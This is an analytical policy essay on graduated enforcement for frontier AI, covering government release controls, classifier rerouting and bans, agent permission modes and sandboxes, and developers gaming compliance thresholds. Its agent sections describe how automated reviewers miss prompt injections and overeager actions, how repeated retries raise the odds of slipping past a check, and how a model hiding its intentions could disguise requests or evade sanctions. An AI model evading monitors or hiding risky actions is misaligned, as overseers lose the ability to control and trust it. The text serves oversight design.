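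OpenAI confirmed two days later that it would comply. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy Stratfor, says the company did so under pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before general release |
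| Legal form | Binding export control directive | Request |
| Who kept or gained access at first | Nobody | Customers the government approved |
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak | Concern about what the model could do |

Each customer still gets a yes or a no, but overall access grows gradually. This avoids much of the damage of the June order. Nobody loses a model they have already built into their business, and if the first hundred customers run into a serious problem, OpenAI can fix it before millions have access. A staged release also lets companies that defend important systems start using the model early. But it can't show how safeguards will hold up against the public, because trusted partners have little reason to attack them as determinedly as a criminal would.

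The method depends on how officials choose which customers get access. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the system was "opaque" and "almost vibes-based," according to the business news site PYMNTS. He thought the government had overreacted to predictable risks because it had dismissed them earlier and never hired the experts it needed. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the wider pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A rejected bank cannot tell what it would have to change to gain approval, while an approved rival gets a better model.

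### The framework nobody can read

The government has a written procedure for frontier models but has not made it public. On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the executive order sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software vulnerabilities. It also calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers share frontier models with the government for review.

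The order says that it doesn't create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that it couldn't lawfully have done so, because a president needs authority from Congress to require permits and the order cites none. The review period is shorter than in a draft that the president had earlier declined to sign. It fell from 90 days to 30, according to a comment on *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

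The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Several critics consider the word "voluntary" misleading. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank focused on technology, had argued by 26 June that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved that the executive order was really a system of compulsory approval.

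They are probably right about how it works in practice. A developer can legally decline to submit a model, but it has seen the Commerce Department use an export control, effective immediately, to remove a model from the market. It doesn't matter much that the threat comes from a different law. If submitting a model means a month's delay and refusing carries even a modest chance of a shutdown like Anthropic's, most developers will submit.

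Using one power to enforce another has drawbacks. The executive order doesn't set out graduated penalties, so the public can't see what steps, if any, come between a refused review and an export control. The EU's AI Act also allows regulators to withdraw a model, but that power is written into the Act, along with who decides and how a provider can challenge a fine. Export controls let officials act quickly, but without a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic said in June that it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through such a process.

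The government has some reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If developers knew exactly which tests it ran, they could train their models to do well on them, and a foreign attacker might learn which weaknesses officials worry about. But the government could still publish which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts and what follows a bad result. The LessWrong comment points out that most employees of AI companies don't have security clearances, so the people building a model may not be allowed to know the rules for releasing it.

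### What happens to a user who asks for something dangerous

Developers have much milder options when the problem is a user rather than a model. With Fable, the first option is to refuse a single request. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
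| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, reading system logs | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the ability. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) also describes a middle option, in which Anthropic allows a request but monitors it.

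A blocked request to Fable goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Fable notifies the user of the switch. A user with an innocent question therefore usually gets an answer, though a less capable one, while an attacker gets nothing that an older model wouldn't have provided. Resilient Cyber reports that, during research on jailbreaks for the article, a question about the academic literature triggered the classifier and Opus 4.8 took over.

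*Fable Is Back*, an article in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, praised the decision to make the rerouting visible. A user who doesn't know about a switch may blame the model for a bad answer or, worse, rely on that answer. The notice also helps attackers, who learn immediately that they have hit the filter and can try different wording. Anthropic presumably decided that most people who see the notice are honest, and the numbers support that assumption.

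Suppose users send 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Roughly 99% of the flags would be mistakes. Rerouting the flagged requests is annoying, but banning everyone who sent them would remove about a hundred innocent people for each attacker.

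These numbers are a strong reason to start with a mild response. They are also a reason to consider repeated flags, because someone flagged by chance is unlikely to be flagged on three separate days. But the filter's mistakes aren't spread evenly across users. A professional who breaks into clients' networks with permission will trigger it every working day, so a rule that suspends anyone after three flags would affect defenders most.

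Vetted access deals with that problem better than another level of enforcement would. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and who authorised it. It therefore intends to block such work in Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Mythos already works this way, with fewer safeguards for a smaller group of users. Vetting takes time and favours large organisations with a reputation, so an independent researcher may be limited to the public model.

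A developer can also loosen its filters again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised its biology filter after the launch so that far fewer harmless questions would trigger it. Blocked biology requests also go to a less capable model. Users benefit from a looser filter without having to appeal.

### Suspensions, bans and appeals

A developer can suspend or close an account for repeated misuse, or for a first offence that is serious enough. Rules based on repetition require a record of earlier misuse, so they can't work for customers whose data the developer doesn't keep.

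Anthropic began keeping data from Fable for 30 days. It says this helps it study jailbreaks and shut down attacks but creates real problems with customers. Banks and hospitals, for example, may not want another company to hold their information. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain the customer's data.

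Anthropic's online transparency hub gives the number of accounts banned for breaking its usage policy and the number of appeals it has processed, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies. Anthropic also published reports in March and August 2025 describing real attempts at misuse, how it detected them and how it responded.

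Totals like these are hard to interpret. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of the users appeal, and 10 of them win. At least 1% of all the bans were wrong, as were 20% of those appealed. The true error rate could be higher than either figure, because many innocent users will give up or switch to a competitor without appealing. It could also be close to 1% if almost everyone with a good case appealed. An independent reviewer could estimate the true rate by checking a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

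A rising number of bans is just as ambiguous. Abuse could be increasing, detection could be improving, or the same people could be coming back. Someone who opens five accounts and loses them all counts as five bans, although the developer may have stopped nothing. To measure repeat bans, a developer would need to report how many banned accounts it had linked to someone it had already removed, and that count would still miss users who hid the connection well.

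How much a ban deters people depends on how hard it is to return. If a new account needs only another email address, a ban delays an attacker by a few minutes, while an honest customer banned by mistake may lose months of saved work. Checking identity documents makes a ban harder to escape because it then applies to a person instead of an account. But the developer must then protect sensitive data, people without suitable documents are shut out, and criminals can sometimes get through with stolen ones.

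Requiring proof of identity for most uses of a chatbot would be intrusive and add little safety. The requirement is easier to defend for the few abilities that could do serious damage. A developer can ask for proof of identity only when someone wants those abilities, and leave the rest of the model open to anyone who provides an email address.

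## How do agent sandboxes respond to risky actions?

Coding agents work under both binary and graduated limits. A sandbox makes some actions impossible, while approval prompts and automated checks handle the rest case by case. People are poor at approving actions, and in one large test they caught only about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated check caught nearly nine in ten. These measures mostly contain an agent rather than deter it, since an agent may not remember a penalty and has little to lose.

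### How an agent gets permission

An agent's permissions determine which actions it may take and which of those it may take without asking. A language model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a request to do something like read a file or run a command. The software around the model then runs the call, refuses it or asks a person.

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents first checks each tool call against the user's "deny" rules, and a match blocks the call even in the most permissive mode. It then applies the session's permission mode, followed by any rules that approve the call in advance. If the call is still undecided, the toolkit can ask a person.

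A permission mode determines which calls need approval, while a sandbox limits what a command can reach while running. If a user approves a script without noticing that it deletes files elsewhere, a sandbox around the script can still prevent the deletion. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same two layers in Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, the operating system stops Codex's commands from writing outside the project's workspace or using the network, and Codex has to ask for approval before exceeding these limits.

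### Deleting files outside the project

Suppose a user asks an agent working in a project folder to clear out old backups, and the agent tries to delete a folder of backups next to the project folder. The result depends on the product and the mode. The table shows the current rules for Anthropic's Claude Code, from Anthropic's *Permission modes* and *Choose a permission mode*, and the rules for Codex as of June 2026.

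| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Read files | Asks the user |
| Claude Code: Accept edits | Edit files and run common file commands inside the project | Asks the user |
| Claude Code: Plan | Read files and explore before proposing a plan | An automated classifier decides, or the user if auto mode is off |
| Claude Code: Auto | Everything the classifier allows | Blocked, unless the user clearly asked for that folder's deletion |
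| Claude Code: Don't ask | Read project files and take actions approved in advance | Refused, unless a rule already allows it |
| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Goes ahead |
| Codex: Read-only | Read files | Asks the user, or refuses if the user has turned prompts off |
| Codex: Workspace write | Edit files and run commands inside the workspace | Asks the user |
| Codex: Auto-review | The same as workspace write | A second AI agent decides |
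| Codex: Full access | Everything | Goes ahead |

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions. Its classifier normally blocks Claude from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift this block by naming both the action and the folder, but a request like "clear out old backups" is probably too vague.

Codex's reviewing agent sorts requests by risk. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests, needs enough evidence of the user's permission to approve high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. Deleting one old backup might be a medium risk, while deleting a company's only copy of its customer records would be a much higher one.

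### Walls and steps

The sandbox boundary is binary, since a command either can write to a folder or can't. But it doesn't prevent damage inside the folders a command can write to. Codex can delete most of the project it is working on without asking, although it keeps the folder containing the project's saved history read-only.

Deny rules are binary too. Telling Claude "don't push" during a conversation sets a weaker limit, because the classifier has to find that instruction in the conversation each time it checks an action. If the software shortens the conversation to save space, the instruction may disappear. A deny rule stays in force because the software stores it separately.

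Claude Code and Codex have graduated responses to repeated refusals. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a harsher response, in which Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

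An agent can go through all these steps within minutes, so this kind of escalation avoids the delays that weaken legal enforcement. The escalation can still be incomplete. If Claude Code reaches the limit while running unattended, the software blocks the action but lets the run continue.

Network rules can also include a step between allowing and blocking. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own policy, which allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This makes sense because an agent often needs to download software, but access to the whole internet would let it send private data anywhere or, like the agents OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in summer 2026, reach other organisations' systems.

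### What people approve and what software misses

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The automated reviewer in Codex approves even more, about 99%. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they seem to pay more attention when asked about a whole task.

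Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). The testers caught only six cases that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943. The share of testers who caught the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

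The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the gap is so large that these problems probably explain only part of it.

Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose different modes for different work.

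A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, so without an automated check there is often no check at all. Sandboxes reduce prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability.

A sandbox can greatly reduce the number of actions that need review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

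Automated approval still misses dangerous actions, at rates that depend on the test:

- In OpenAI's artificial cases of an agent going too far to finish its task, the reviewer missed 9.7%.
- It missed 0.7% of prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raised this to 9.8%, though the researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious.
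- Claude Code's classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it.
- An earlier version missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had been overeager and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

These tests used different actions, so they can't show which product is safer. They also don't measure how often either system misses danger in everyday work, where dangerous requests are rare.

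The miss rates help explain why both products count refusals. If a check misses 11% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has about a 30% chance of getting one through within three attempts and a 90% chance within 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a check that has refused a command will probably refuse a similar one. Even so, limiting the number of attempts reduces the chance that a dangerous action gets through.

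A low limit can also penalize well-behaved agents. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, such an agent would collect 20 refusals in about 5,000 reviewed actions. Returning to manual approval is a reasonable response, but permanently banning the agent wouldn't be.

Codex's reviewer also checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox without review. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that problem.

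### Can a sanction deter an agent?

Deterrence requires an offender to know about a penalty, want to avoid it and change its behaviour as a result. A company can usually do all three. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) considers what graduated sanctions can achieve when the offender is an AI agent. It proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, somewhat as volunteers maintain Wikipedia. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning. Further violations lead to limits on how often it can contribute, then suspended privileges, and eventually a ban.

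Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so they may not remember an earlier warning. A limit of ten contributions an hour still works because the system enforces it. Johnson therefore argues that sanctions on such agents mainly contain the damage. Sanctions can deter agents that have lasting memory, as well as operators (the people or companies running the agents) who pay attention. At the higher levels of sanction, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

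Johnson also separates malfunction from hostile behaviour. Random errors suggest a software fault, while consistently biased decisions suggest an intention to manipulate the system. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, which is a precaution rather than a punishment, like driving restrictions for people with epilepsy. Its votes count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue, but it moves up the enforcement ladder only if its operator fails to repair it in time.

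The proposal is reasonable but untested. Johnson simulated 100 agents to evaluate other parts of the system, and the simulation never used the sanctions.

For deterrence to work, an agent needs both memory and something it wants to keep. A coding agent has no savings or career, and its operator can replace a banned copy with a new one. The agent might still avoid a sanction that would stop it from finishing its task, but it could do so by hiding the risky action rather than giving it up.

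Agents can change course after a refusal. Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. But the refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach or stop, so the agent may simply be following that instruction. The language models in the simulated market may have done the same with enforcement notices. Changing course is useful within a session, but it isn't evidence that penalties deter the agent.

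Operators can also run many copies of one model, and those copies are likely to have the same weaknesses. If one of 1,000 copies deletes a customer's files, suspending that copy leaves 999 others that might do the same. It would be better to tighten the permissions of all 1,000 until someone finds the cause.

Deterring a company that runs agents is still possible, but harder than deterring one whose employees make the decisions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes companies can predict and control their risks. An agent chooses how to reach its goal, so its user may not foresee what it will do. The developer may know about a weakness in the model that customers don't know about, without knowing how they use the model.

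Fines can still work, because a company can take precautions without predicting an agent's exact mistake. It may not know which folder an agent will wrongly delete, but it can keep backups and limit the agent to one project. Escalating fines give the company a reason to do so, and the sandbox contains the agent whether or not the fines work. Requiring an employee to approve every action would be a poor substitute. Reed and colleagues warn that people may approve an AI's suggestions without checking them, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that most would.

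### The case for an unconditional stop

An unconditional stop lets an authorised person halt an agent without first showing that it did anything wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that drastic penalties against companies were too damaging to use. Stopping an agent usually does little damage, since its operator can restart it an hour later, so a threat to stop it is much more credible than a threat to close a business.

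Microsoft has proposed making human control a basic requirement for its models. Its draft code of conduct requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft, published in September, is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, compares it to a constitution for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

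Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He also said that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

The comparison supports stopping an agent unconditionally because an error and an attack can look the same at first. An agent that is deleting 100 files a minute could delete 1,000 during a ten-minute discussion about the cause. The operator can stop it first and investigate afterwards.

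A code of conduct alone can't guarantee that a model will stop. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and training may not make a model follow it every time. The operator also needs a switch that works without the model's cooperation and that the model can't change.

Stopping halfway through a task can also do harm, for example by leaving a customer database split between two systems. An operator could let the agent continue until it reaches a safe point, but then the stop would depend on the agent's judgement. Dividing the work into small steps that a person can undo is safer, but it takes more preparation, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

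People may not notice a problem in time, so it matters what happens when nobody responds to an approval prompt. If Claude tries to delete an especially important location, such as the user's whole home folder, Claude Code asks for approval in the terminal, even in bypass mode. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the deletion. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. Users can turn off this protection in bypass mode, but only before the session starts, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS".

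## How do developers game the steps?

A rule that becomes stricter at a threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. They can build a smaller model, or build the same model and change what the regulator measures. The second response is worse for safety because the developer avoids the stricter duties without reducing the danger. Nobody has yet shown that a developer trained a model just under a legal compute threshold. Disputes so far have mostly been about what counts as a release and what a company's own policy required.

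### What crossing a line costs

Suppose a state puts new duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and complying costs $5 million. A developer has planned a model slightly above that threshold, and the extra training would be worth $3 million. Crossing the threshold would leave the developer $2 million worse off, so it stays just below. A developer with $6 million to gain would cross. The developers that bunch just below the threshold are those that would gain something by crossing, but less than $5 million.

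Legislators could instead split the duties into three equal steps, at 1, 2 and 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, each costing about $1.67 million. The developer with $3 million to gain would then cross the first threshold and keep $1.33 million. But a developer planning a model just above the second or third threshold would have a new reason to stay below it.

To compare the two designs, suppose developers plan 12 models just above each of the three lines, and the gains from crossing are spread evenly between zero and $10 million.

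| | One line | Three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of crossing a line | $5 million | $1.67 million |
| Models that stop short at each line | 6 | 2 |
| Models that stop short in total | 6 | 6 |
| Average value each one gives up | $2.5 million | $0.83 million |
| Total value given up | $15 million | $5 million |

Splitting one threshold into three smaller steps weakens the incentive to stop just below each one, but developers now have three places to bunch, and just as many models stop short. Stopping short does waste only a third as much. If most models were near the first threshold, splitting would also reduce the bunching, because few developers would ever face the other two steps.

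A developer that hides its extra training does better than one that stops. In the original example, stopping short earns nothing, crossing openly loses $2 million, and crossing secretly earns $3 million if nobody finds out.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on notches comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

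They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour and discouraged firms from having between 50 and about 58 employees. The cost jumped by only about a fifth of one average wage at 50 employees, but then rose with each additional worker. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment, because French wages are slow to fall.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, instead attribute the spike to under-reporting. The usual data are the headcounts employers write on their tax returns. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated headcounts from payroll records, the spike disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The share leaving out exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50, the share leaving out two jumped among firms with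 51, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes wouldn't produce.

Employers risked little by misreporting their headcount on the tax return, because an error there brought no tax penalty, while a wrong payroll declaration could bring heavy fines. The tax return figure was also often the only public one, so a union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. The share of firms with a council jumped from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

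Garicano and colleagues knew that the jump was weaker in payroll data. They argued that their cost estimate still held because it depends mainly on a general shortage of larger firms rather than on the spike. They also found that firms just under 50 workers were unusually productive, as would happen if productive firms chose to stay small. False headcounts could produce that pattern too, since a firm with 55 workers that declares 49 looks more productive than it is. Declared headcounts do bunch below 50, but the bunching greatly overstates how many firms really stopped growing.

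Not every threshold produces a visible spike. Garicano and colleagues cite research on countries including Italy and India that found firms grew more slowly just below a threshold, with little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes. Patchy enforcement or poor data might explain the difference.

AI developers calculate their own training compute and few outsiders can check it, as with the headcount that French firms report on their tax returns. Chips are easier to measure, and they clearly bunch just below thresholds. Nvidia's H20, for example, scored just under an American export limit.

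### The routes open to AI developers

Showing that a developer gamed a rule takes evidence of motive as well as behaviour, and no route in the table has both yet.

| Route | Why it might work | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Training just under a compute threshold | The duties start at a fixed number | Only alleged |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | Small modifications don't count as a new model | Only alleged |
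| Moving compute to distillation or inference | Thresholds count training compute | Consistent with gaming, but lower costs explain it as well |
| Staying under a revenue test | The heaviest duties cover only large companies | Only alleged |
| Calling a release a preview or a minor update | Reports are due for new or substantially changed models | Consistent with gaming |
| Keeping a model internal | Some duties begin at release | The gap is shown, but its deliberate use is only alleged |
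| Choosing weak tests | The developer measures its own model | Consistent with gaming |

### Staying under a compute threshold

Experts disagree about how easy compute thresholds are to game. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Some praised compute as easy to measure and check, while others called it gameable. They widely agreed that it shouldn't be the only test of whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The experts gave these opinions before California's law existed, so the survey shows that gaming a compute threshold is plausible but doesn't show that any developer has done it.

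Counting models doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's estimate of how many models exceed each threshold doesn't show how many were just below it. Outsiders would struggle to tell 9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26, and a developer might stop at the lower figure because it ran out of money.

The simplest trick would be to train a base model to just below the threshold and continue training it afterwards. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), blocks this by counting later training too. A base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs therefore crosses the threshold if its developer adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

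Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the threshold is 10^25 FLOPs. A company that stops at 9 × 10^24 avoids the provider's duties, even if it has made the model much better at hacking. The rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but it creates a notch, and removing a model's safeguards can take far less than a third of its original compute.

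Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. They thought it unlikely that the mini models had crossed 10^26 operations. No American law then used that threshold, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make small models anyway, because they are cheaper to run. Models below a compute threshold can therefore gain the abilities of larger ones even when no developer is trying to avoid the threshold.

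A distilled model's compute total also depends on whether generating its training data counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate its training data. The model is above the threshold if the data counts and below it if not. The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data in its explanation of training compute, but California's definition doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about training runs that fail and have to restart, and about experiments that add nothing to the final model. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

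These thresholds don't count inference, the computation a model uses while answering. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs and let it run ten times as long on each question. The developer would pay for the extra computation every time someone used the model, so this approach suits a mass-market chatbot less well than a few valuable tasks, which could include finding software vulnerabilities.

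### Staying under a revenue test

California's $500 million revenue test adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid it by putting its model in a small subsidiary. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue still counts as large if its parent company has $10 billion.

Ownership without control doesn't count, however, so a laboratory could depend on a rich investor and remain small. The test also uses figures from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 wouldn't become large until January 2028, by which time it might have released several models. It would benefit from this delay without having to game the rule.

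Staying below the $500 million revenue threshold on purpose makes sense only for a company very close to it. A developer with $502 million in sales might delay some invoices until January, but one with $600 million would have to turn away about $100 million of business. The legislature raised the threshold from $100 million while writing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That spared mid-sized developers and made the threshold relevant to fewer companies.

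### Previews, updates and late reports

Several disputes in 2025 were about safety reports that developers published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March with the label "experimental" and said it would publish the model card, a short document about the model's abilities and safety, when the model became generally available. The public could already use the model, and the card came out about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking commitments from a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

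OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without one. Researchers at rival laboratories publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a model card in August.

All three cases are consistent with gaming. Google's label and OpenAI's description each served as a reason not to publish on release day. But there is no evidence that either company chose its words for that purpose, and a rushed team could also have finished its paperwork late. GPT-4.1 may really have posed no new danger, in which case readers would have learned little from a long report.

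Google's label probably wouldn't have worked under California's law, which took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer must publish its report by the time it makes a new model available to third parties. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which could cover a preview for a dozen outside testers but almost certainly not one for millions of subscribers.

Minor updates are a bigger weakness. The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to count. A developer could make ten updates in a year, none of them substantial by its own definition, and finish with a very different model. It could also have good reasons to update often, such as repairing safeguards, so frequent updates alone don't prove that it is gaming the rule.

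### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under California's law came within weeks. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated its hacking capability as High. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

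OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High rating for hacking came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The model hadn't shown that ability in tests, and an internal safety group agreed. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it.

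Two parts of this defence are weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also says the model can "take on long-running tasks". The same passage says a user can steer the model while it works, so it doesn't quite contradict the defence, but the difference between a long task and long-range autonomy is a subtle one to base a legal duty on.

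The timing of OpenAI's clarification is also a problem, because OpenAI published it with the model, when the narrower reading meant it didn't have to add safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. California lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have amended the text openly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

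OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. The statute also protects statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that protection covers what OpenAI said about its compliance, not a failure to comply. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't wouldn't meet the duty to comply.

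The accusation remains unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. This secrecy is normal for a prosecutor, but it means other developers don't know whether an unclear framework protects the developer that wrote it. If it does, they will have another reason to write vague ones.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also use a powerful model for its own research and delay or skip the release. Large developers still have to send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public report is due only when they make the model available to outsiders.

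The Hugging Face break-in exposed a related gap. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, and no California disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend its AI law to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

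Covering internal models might not have been enough. Under the statute, most events, including a developer's loss of control over a model, count as critical safety incidents only if they involve a death, an injury or a far larger catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour. If a released model had hacked a company without hurting anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have had to report it either. OpenAI's proposed wording would fix this because it depends on the security breach rather than on injuries.

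None of this suggests that OpenAI kept its models internal to avoid a duty, and its request suggests the opposite. Critics quoted by The Next Web, however, found it convenient for a company to advertise how dangerous its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing down. The incentive to keep models internal will grow as they become more useful for research, because a developer can then earn a large return from a model it never sells.

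### Weak tests and models that recognise them

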